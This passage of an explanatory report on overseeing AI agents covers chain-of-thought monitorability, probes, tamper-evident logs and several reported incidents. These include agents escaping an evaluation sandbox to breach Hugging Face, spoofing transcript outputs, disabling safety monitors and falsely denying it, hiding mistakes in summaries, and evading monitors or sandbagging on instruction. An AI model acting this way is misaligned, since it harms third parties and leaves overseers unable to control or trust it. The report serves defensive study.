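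$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With the professor's hint and *k* = 16, Google's Gemma 3 4B averaged close to 0.9, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was a data tag or a pattern of black squares marking an option, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three.

A model can score 0.9 even if it mentions the hint in only 13.4 per cent of its texts. If that rate is the same for every question and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.866¹⁶, or about 0.9. That is good enough for an engineer who can rerun an agent 16 times after a fault, but a monitor has to decide from the one text the agent wrote.

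Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's influence that passes through the model's written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. In principle, one can give the model the question without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. If the model then leans towards the hinted answer, the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning can do this even when it never mentions the hint. A developer reading it would see a slanted argument without being able to tell that the hint had caused the slant.

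They argue convincingly that a text can leave out a hint and still have some value. This is less reassuring for debugging, because fixing a fault usually requires knowing the cause that the text left out.

### What a monitor can detect

A monitor may not need a complete explanation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates monitorability from faithfulness. When a dangerous action requires reasoning, monitoring works only if the agent writes the incriminating part of that reasoning in a form the monitor can read. The rest can be vague or incomplete.

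OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from tests built on this idea. An agent performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the agent did. In some tests, the researchers change the agent's surroundings, such as by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's answer. In others, they ask the monitor which steps the agent took on a problem with few routes to a solution, or about a property of the agent's work that they can check separately, such as whether it cheated on a programming task.

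The score depends on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone. In its basic form the score is their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 but a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that catches 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the others scores 0.72.

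Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions, and they generally did better with longer texts. But Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most text lengths, whether the monitor saw only the reasoning or the actions as well.

Most of the drop came from Astra writing very little, and sometimes nothing. In several tests, the gap between the models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. The gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in one on health questions that involved a patient's opinion. In these tests, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasons looked independent of that information, much as in the hint experiments.

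Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but this didn't always mean that Astra behaved better. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully.

Reading the chain of thought can also mislead a monitor. In a test with impossible programming tasks, the monitor wrongly flagged some of Sol's runs, partly because the chain of thought described workarounds that Sol had tried and then undone. A cautious maker could have one monitor judge only the actions and another judge both the actions and the reasoning, then investigate the cases where they disagree.

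### What training does to the text

OpenAI found in 2025 that penalties can teach a model to hide bad thoughts. Because of this, it has a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results.

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. A new automated check found that some training runs for released models had graded their written reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, several faster "Instant" models and two small ones, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic has reported a comparable mistake in its own training.

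These accidents are only weak evidence that grading is harmless. The damage probably depends on what the grader rewards and how often. A grader that incidentally saw the reasoning while scoring answer quality might put little pressure on a model to hide anything, but one that looked for signs of misconduct would put strong pressure on it. The disclosures are stronger evidence that the policy is hard to follow, since OpenAI meant not to grade the reasoning and discovered only after releasing the models that it had.

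### How far models can control their own reasoning

Researchers use "controllability" to mean a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. A low score is better for diagnosis, because a model with this ability might also be able to keep something out of its chain of thought.

In March 2026, a group from three universities and OpenAI published a large test of whether models can control their written reasoning, described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The researchers gave models problems with instructions about how to reason, such as working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Success rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek's R1 to 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models stayed below 10 per cent. When such instructions applied to their final answers, the same models followed them between 37.8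 and 69.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, used it several times, wrote that it had slipped, and then used it four more times.

OpenAI took the low scores as encouraging. Six months later it published much higher ones for Astra.

| Model | Chains of thought controlled | Length of text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters | The Decoder |
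| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750–1,250 tokens | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750–1,250 tokens | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750–1,250 tokens | OpenAI |

The figures for GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra are comparable because OpenAI used the same suite, the same three sets of questions and texts of similar length. The figures for the two older models are not comparable with these. Longer texts are harder for models to control, and 10,000 characters of English is about 2,500 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. Reading the table as a rise from 0.3 to 60.9 per cent would overstate the change, but the comparable figures still rose by a factor of about 36 between GPT-5.5 and Astra.

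Even when the texts compared are equal in length, Astra's may come from harder questions, because Astra usually writes less than Sol. But the March study found that harder questions make control more difficult, so this difference would tend to lower Astra's score and can't easily explain the rise.

In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told not to reason about the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. The question required only recalling a fact, so Astra didn't need to work it out in writing. The example is little evidence of whether it could carry out a long intrusion or a complicated repair without written reasoning.

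Controllability also differs from a tendency to conceal. The suite measures whether a model obeys an explicit instruction, and an agent that can write in alternating capitals on request may never hide anything unprompted.

OpenAI therefore tested evasion more directly by telling Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it from the monitors. Astra sometimes succeeded, and did so more often than Sol against monitors that saw only the chain of thought. Evasion almost never succeeded against a highly sensitive monitor designed for the task, which saw both reasoning and actions. Astra could also deliberately underperform on a test without the monitor detecting it. These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed, but in some cases it tried to avoid detection merely because it knew about the monitor. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI's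 chief scientist called it "very valid" to worry that models might learn to evade monitors completely.

OpenAI's main reassurance is that it found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. If it can't, concealment is mostly a risk on tasks that the model can do without writing out its reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the evidence doesn't justify OpenAI's confidence. The objection is reasonable because OpenAI may have missed some hidden reasoning.

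Even if OpenAI is right, models can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. With written reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer and so left no room to write out the working elsewhere. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, suggest that the tasks it can do this way may now be about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would take.

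Nobody has explained why controllability rose so sharply. In the March study, reinforcement learning had reduced it by more than a factor of ten, but in Astra it increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that significant direct grading of the written reasoning did not cause the increase. It found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without writing. A model that doesn't need the text may be freer to write whatever someone asks for, but a correlation can't establish that this caused the increase.

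The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, didn't reverse the trend. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, describes it as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. This result measures evasion, so it can't be compared directly with the three earlier figures, the last of which was 60.9 per cent.

### Agents that suspect a test

Makers also use the chain of thought to interpret their safety tests. If an agent behaves well, they need to know whether it did so because it recognised the test. In an early case, described in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI trained two models to reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the other. OpenAI warned that the models might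 also have become better at noticing tests.

Models now often write that they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often suspected a test and the evaluators had only three days.

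OpenAI tried to make its own comparison more realistic by using 54,218 real programming tasks from its employees. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had both models produce the next turn. Its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, which is 53 per cent fewer for Astra. Astra wrote about being tested in 9.6 per cent of these tasks and Sol in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which it found either model writing about being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags.

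This check depends on the text whose reliability is in doubt. A model that suspected a test but didn't write that down would remain in the comparison. OpenAI also judged misconduct by reading the chains of thought, and its other tests had shown that Astra's contain less incriminating material than Sol's. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from Astra writing less about what it was doing. OpenAI's other tests scored actions, and their results suggest a real improvement. In one, Astra never tried to get round a refusal from an automated reviewer, while Sol tried to in 5 per cent of runs.

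*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, raises the broader objection that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's published tests while only pretending to be aligned. This is hard to refute from behaviour alone, which is why researchers want a reliable view of the model's reasoning.

Agents sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested, and the rate at which they do so is becoming harder to interpret. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a later model showed fewer, that could mean it suspected tests less often or that it had stopped writing its suspicions down. OpenAI acknowledges that written reasoning may not stay legible as training continues.

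### Other ways to see an agent's reasons

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that makers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. The easiest step is to protect the chain of thought by never training on it. The 2025 experiments support this precaution, and an automated check like the one that caught OpenAI's mistake can help enforce it. Astra's results suggest that this precaution isn't enough, if OpenAI is right that it didn't grade Astra's chain of thought.

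The rule is also hard to define. OpenAI counts rewards for shorter or tidier reasoning as pressure on the text. A reward for finishing quickly might also shorten the reasoning, even if nobody grades the reasoning itself. Makers also have commercial reasons to hide unedited reasoning from customers, but they can do so without training on it.

Another approach is to train models to report their own faults, as in the "confessions" method OpenAI described in December 2025. After answering, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this account only for honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, which weakens the incentive to lie in the account. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

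That is promising, but a model can confess only to faults it can recognise. An agent that mistook every junction for an ordinary folder would honestly report that it had stayed inside the mirror. Newer models also don't always report problems they have detected. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. In Apollo's simulation, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim when a person asked a follow-up question. OpenAI mentions confessions only as a possible part of future monitoring.

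Probes read a model's activations, so they don't rely on what the model writes about its reasoning. In 2025 Apollo Research trained a simple probe on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish honest from deceptive responses. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in Apollo's tests. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

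One difficulty is that deception may be rare, in which case most of the probe's flags could be wrong. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of the rest, then in 100,000 responses it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. Fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. The probe is therefore more useful for choosing which responses to investigate than for deciding whether a response was deceptive.

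OpenAI uses probes in roughly this way, as the first stage of its monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company sets the probes to flag too much, and that a model-based reviewer checks the flagged activity plus a random 5 per cent of what the probes clear. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still testing whether the probes detect unanticipated kinds of misconduct.

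The random sample is much better at catching long campaigns than single mistakes. If the probes miss every piece of an agent's misconduct and OpenAI samples each piece independently, the chance of reviewing at least one of *n* pieces is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5 per cent for a single deletion and about 90 per cent for an intrusion of 45 pieces.

OpenAI replayed the behaviour from the Hugging Face intrusion with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original incident. No outsider has published a check of this result, and the replay doesn't show how much the probes contributed, because the monitors also read reasoning and actions. OpenAI skips the probe stage for its most advanced training runs and its employees' coding agents, and sends that activity straight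 to the reviewer.

Probes may also lose their value if makers train against them. A model penalised whenever a probe detects deception could learn to behave honestly, or to represent deception in a form the probe doesn't detect. Researchers would find it hard to tell which it had learned, because they have no independent record of what a model "believes". Makers would then need to keep some probes out of training, as they try to do with the chain of thought.

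Makers can also avoid designs that let a model reason at length without writing. In one such design, recurrent depth, the model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example went through its layers ten times for each token, it could do all 1,000 steps before its first token and write only the answer. Other designs feed the internal numbers back into the model in place of words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that such reasoning limits what people can see, even if nobody trains the model to hide anything.

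Whether Astra uses such a design is disputed. Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had developed it partly with a technique that makes the model more capable but hides its reasoning. Forkast identifies the technique as recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" but gave no details, according to Infobae. OpenAI later wrote that it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain the difference in controllability. That leaves open whether the architecture changed, and whether any such change helped Astra do more without writing out its reasoning.

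The case for avoiding these designs rests mainly on how they work, because nobody has published a comparison of otherwise similar models with and without them. A company that gave them up might also fall behind competitors that didn't, so a promise by one maker may not last. OpenAI has made a looser commitment not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not specify the limit when it made the commitment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now measures monitorability during training as well as before release.

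## Can the records be complete and safe from tampering?

An agent's chain of thought or action log is useful only if it covers the activity in question and nobody has altered it. Cryptography can expose later alterations with little overhead, but it wouldn't have prevented most of the problems OpenAI had with its records and monitors in 2026. Agents put false results into their own transcripts and worked in places that weren't monitored, and staff investigated an early alert but let the activity continue.

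### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A tamper-evident log uses hashes, the same short codes that make selective disclosure possible. A hash is often 32 bytes long, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each code depends on the one before it. Let *e*ᵢ be the *i*th entry in the log, *H* the hash function, and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data end to end. Starting from a fixed value *h*₀, the recorder computes

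$$h_i = H\big(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H(e_i)\big)$$

Suppose entry 500 records that an agent deleted a folder, and someone later changes the entry to show that the agent only opened it. The code *h*₅₀₀ changes, and so does every code after it. An auditor who kept a copy of the last code can recompute the chain and find that the last code no longer matches the copy.

The auditor's copy is essential because someone who controls the whole log can change entry 500, recompute all the later codes and leave a chain that looks consistent. The recorder must therefore send its latest code to someone else at regular intervals. If it does this every minute, an intruder who takes over the recorder can secretly rewrite at most the last minute of entries.

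A chain is slow to check. To confirm that the first of 1,048,576 entries belongs to the log, an auditor needs the hashes of all the others, about 33.6 megabytes of data. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, needs far less. The recorder hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries, and writing *m*ᵢ for *H*(*e*ᵢ), the steps are

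$$m_{12} = H(m_1 \,\|\, m_2), \qquad m_{34} = H(m_3 \,\|\, m_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(m_{12} \,\|\, m_{34})$$

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the log's keeper gives the auditor that entry and the hashes *m*₄ and *m*₁₂, but not the other three entries. The auditor hashes the entry to get *m*₃, combines it with *m*₄ to get *m*₃₄, combines that with *m*₁₂, and compares the result with a copy of the root obtained earlier.

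Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof that an entry is in it. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Another short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Web browsers such as Chrome rely on public logs of this kind to help expose fraudulent website certificates.

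### What a tamper-evident log can't show

A Merkle proof shows that an entry was in the log when the auditor received the root, but not that the entry was true. The misleading file paths in the junction case and Volkswagen's emissions results would both pass every check.

The proof also cannot show that the log is complete. If the entries are numbered, removing one leaves a gap, but an action that was never recorded has no number. To find omissions, an auditor has to compare the log with a second source that covers the same activity, much as an accountant compares a company's books with its bank statements.

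### The Hugging Face intrusion and the early alerts

The intrusion began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

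OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but the agents shared an internal store of software packages, which they turned into a message board and a route to the internet. The unsolved set accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, starting with login credentials that some of its users had accidentally exposed online.

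OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

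On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. The next day responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and set up a replacement store, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

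OpenAI stopped the evaluation after an alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered that alert. OpenAI accepts that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response. But better records might not have helped on 27 June, at least, because the responders already had evidence of the message board and decided to let the run continue.

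### What investigators could reconstruct

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on two main sets of records. One is a copy of the message board made on 20 July. Its 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other is about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought.

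The investigators matched messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could follow the attack from the agent that posted working credentials on 10 July to the one that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers the next afternoon. Much of this evidence survived by luck, because the agents had written the messages for each other on a board that OpenAI hadn't designed as a log.

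Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. An action log would not have explained why they still spent days attacking another company. Their chains of thought showed that they expected a model to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

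METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer. The investigators didn't have time to check that analysis carefully, though the quotations they published support it.

### What was missing

To estimate how much was missing from their records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the messages. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the set contained only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

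A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If 3 per cent of the roughly 63,000 text messages (about 1,900) had no matching transcript, a random sample of 100 would still miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The test also can't detect messages sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages that passed through the package store, but agents also exchanged files through outside services.

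Some gaps had ordinary technical causes. Each agent ran its commands in a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, and when a container reset, the agent's recent activity disappeared from its transcript. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. The new package store set up on 6 July started without the old messages, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.

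How OpenAI selected the transcripts also affected what METR could learn from them. OpenAI first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for studying how the attack worked, but METR couldn't use them to tell how many agents saw the board and stayed out of the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from agents that had used the board whether or not they attacked anyone. METR could then estimate that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined the attack.

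At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what. It is therefore unclear how much further the attack would have gone before Hugging Face shut it down.

The investigators also had more text than they could read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the intrusion. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have noticed. It also said the investigation would have been impossible in the time available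 without AI help.

### False results in the transcripts

The agents believed that a model would read their transcripts, which gave them a reason to falsify the transcripts. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in its set showed a clear interest in doing so. Some developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript shows an agent telling the computer to print "REAL" and the computer printing "SPOOFTEST" instead.

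At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false results of this kind. All those METR found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none. It argues that agents capable of hiding their tampering completely would probably have left intermediate attempts behind. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on investigators being able to recognise those attempts.

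OpenAI's technical report appears to contradict this. It describes attempts by the company's models to erase or alter outputs and logs, but concludes that none of the observed attempts "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

The two findings could be compatible if they refer to different kinds of tampering. A log can accurately record the output it received, even if an agent falsified that output. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a stored log, while METR means that some stored transcripts contain false outputs. METR also found no agent that had managed to edit its transcript afterwards.

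OpenAI may also keep separate logs for its graders and monitors that the false outputs never reached. METR's report gives some reason to doubt this, because METR guesses that a model checking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones METR received. If monitors read those transcripts, OpenAI's statement is too broad.

OpenAI may instead have been describing a different set of attempts, since the same passage discusses behaviour during training. ExploitGym's scorer didn't read transcripts, so a false output in one couldn't have affected the score. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims. Comparing the 96 transcripts with the logs that OpenAI's monitors read would probably settle the matter.

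A hash chain would have helped little against these false results, because the log would have sealed "SPOOFTEST" just as it would a genuine output. It would have been more useful against agents that wanted to remove evidence afterwards. An agent also had to set up the deception through actions that appeared in its transcript. If those entries are sealed, an investigator can find where the deception became possible and be suspicious of every later output.

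Agents can also mislead through records they write themselves. During a long task, a model may summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used these summaries to cover up mistakes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes one example, in which an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked.

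OpenAI detected this kind of instruction in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The fall is encouraging, but the figures include only what the monitor recognised. Mediafax also reports that on 18 July an unreleased model in the Astra family added unrelated instructions to 27 summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI discovered this 22 days later, on 9 August, although the evidence had been in the record throughout.

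### The agents that disabled monitoring in October

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring while doing ordinary programming work. The fullest accounts are Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* and Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026).

In the first case, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' Slack feedback into test tasks and told it not to send any messages. After the agent had processed 82 items, the monitor tried to record a concern but couldn't save it, and the work stopped. The researcher told the agent to save the data elsewhere and try again, and the agent passed the job to a subagent it had started.

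At first the main agent decided that the ban on messages didn't cover automatic safety alerts. The subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and told the subagent to switch them off. The monitor kept saving its findings, but nobody received an alert. The main agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

In the second case, on 6 October, a user asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from existing code. Another agent had warned it never to disable the monitor, even temporarily. When Astra delegated the work, it weakened this requirement, asking only for monitoring "as appropriate" to the code it was copying. Both Astra and its subagent took this as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that required it to be absent.

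Astra reported that the work was finished without mentioning the monitor. When asked directly, it said it had not removed the running monitor, a statement OpenAI calls false. A log of the code changes would show the removal, but a user who relied on Astra's account would have no reason to check it.

OpenAI detected both cases the same day, according to Mynavi News. Neither case received the company's highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages the security team, and OpenAI's systems didn't automatically stop the work. OpenAI also disclosed several other cases in which an agent had launched new software with monitoring switched off. Help Net Security explains that the agent itself was still monitored in these cases.

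TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* reports instead that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the models involved because they were less capable. That is hard to reconcile with detection on the same day. TechRadar also reports that OpenAI had not previously required monitoring for models equivalent to GPT-6 Luna, and may have confused that gap with the two October cases.

OpenAI doesn't yet have a satisfactory explanation, but it is considering two. The agents may have been overzealous in following instructions, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) puts it, or they may have a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

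Some evidence suggests the agents were overzealous. In both cases, an agent read an instruction about its work too broadly and applied it to the monitor. Even the altered test has an innocent explanation, since a programmer who leaves out a component when copying code would normally update the tests to match.

But both sets of agents considered keeping the monitor before deciding against it, and one set had received an explicit warning. Astra's denial is also hard to explain as excessive diligence. Astra could still have been covering up a mistake rather than following a plan to avoid monitoring, since GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden other kinds of mistakes in its summaries.

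Two published cases can't settle this. OpenAI would need to know how often agents remove other components under similar conditions. It plans to use paired evaluations. For example, agents could get the same copying task with either a monitor or a harmless usage counter that isn't in the original code. If they dropped both equally often, overzealousness would be the more likely explanation. If they dropped the monitor much more often, that would be evidence of a tendency to evade it. The company also plans to rerun the agents many times from the same point and to probe their activations.

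The answer matters for training because a model that doesn't understand why a monitor is important might only need clearer instructions, while one that tends to evade monitoring has a more serious problem. The software that runs the agents needs the same protection in either case.

### Coverage, detection and response

OpenAI monitored many of its agents before the intrusion. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that the company had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert.

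The low rate of alerts in these figures comes from a well-monitored area, so it offers little reassurance about parts of the company with less monitoring. OpenAI explains in its technical report that its monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a research evaluation.

Whether monitoring stops a harmful run depends on three things. Let *c* be the chance that a monitor covers the run, *d* the chance that it detects the problem if it does, and *r* the chance that someone stops the run after an alert. The chance of stopping it is

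$$c \times d \times r$$

If coverage were 0.9, detection 0.8 and response 0.5 (invented values), the chance of stopping the run would be 36 per cent. Raising detection to 0.95 would increase this to about 43 per cent, while raising response to 0.9 instead would increase it to about 65 per cent. On 27 June OpenAI had both coverage and detection, but the staff who responded didn't stop the run.

The layered monitoring that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 is meant to improve all three. When the company replayed the July intrusion, the system's probes and reviewer raised an alert well before the breach.

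That is a good result, but OpenAI had studied the intrusion in detail before it tested the new monitors, and it acknowledges that hindsight helped it recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. A replay of an incident that the monitors' designers had never seen would be a stronger test. The replay also couldn't show what people would have done with the alert. In June, responders traced the activity to an improvised message board and still let it continue. OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause work unless they can quickly rule out a false alarm may be at least as important as the monitors.

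### Design rules

A recorder has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, and running it as a separate program on the same machine may not be enough. During the July events, agents gained full control of some machines and of the package store that held their messages. Investigators copied the message board only after this, so METR couldn't completely rule out that an agent had altered it. A safer design immediately sends each record to another system, where the agent's machine has no permission to change or delete it. The recorder can also send the latest Merkle root to an outside organisation, so even the maker can't secretly rewrite the log.

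An external recorder needs independent evidence of what the agent did. If it receives only the transcript from the agent's machine, it will store any false output the agent has put in that transcript. Equipment at the edge of the network can record which addresses the agent contacted, and sensors on the host machine can record which programs ran. OpenAI is adding more sensors of this kind. These records can show that a transcript doesn't match the agent's actions, though they won't reveal the agent's reasons.

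The discovery of OpenAI's part in the intrusion shows the value of a second source. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the address of OpenAI's package store. Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected the events by comparing what they had found.

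If two recorders each missed 5 per cent of actions and their failures were unrelated, only 0.25 per cent of actions would go unrecorded. But if both recorders run on the same machine or depend on the same administrator account, one intruder could disable both, so the second would add much less protection.

Monitoring should also extend automatically to everything an agent launches. In the Astra case, the instruction to keep the monitor became weaker as one agent passed it to another. A firmer instruction might help, but it is safer to have the system that starts new programs refuse to run any without the required monitor. OpenAI has updated the automatic reviewer of its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for each category of work, and to shut down any work that doesn't meet the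 requirements. Until that system is running, the company depends heavily on the reviewer to notice attempts to disable monitoring.

Finally, an alert has to reach someone who will act on it. In the Slack case, the findings were saved but nobody heard about them. Engineers often guard against this with regular test messages. If an hourly message doesn't arrive, for example, the security team knows that real alerts may not be getting through.

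The person who receives a real alert also needs clear grounds for stopping the work. OpenAI is writing rules that would make unauthorised communication between agents a reason to escalate, and is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if on-call staff don't answer an alert. The automatic shutdown wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when the on-call staff did respond, so the rules about when to stop a run matter more in a case like that.

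## What outside auditors and investigators need to verify a claim

A maker with secure records and a quick security team may still fail to convince outsiders that its diagnosis is right, because it has a stake in the answer and usually decides which records they see. Even a maker acting in good faith can be wrong, as Tesla was when it concluded that the car in *Benavides* had never sent its crash data. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and METR disagree about tampering with transcripts, because they can't see the logs that OpenAI's monitors read.

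The access an outsider needs depends on the claim. Suppose the maker of the agent in the junction case said that the agent deleted the live files, that it did so because it mistook the junctions for ordinary folders, and that nothing in its training had encouraged careless deletion. An outsider could check the first claim without access to the model, using an action log that gave each file's real location and, ideally, a record from the computer's operating system.

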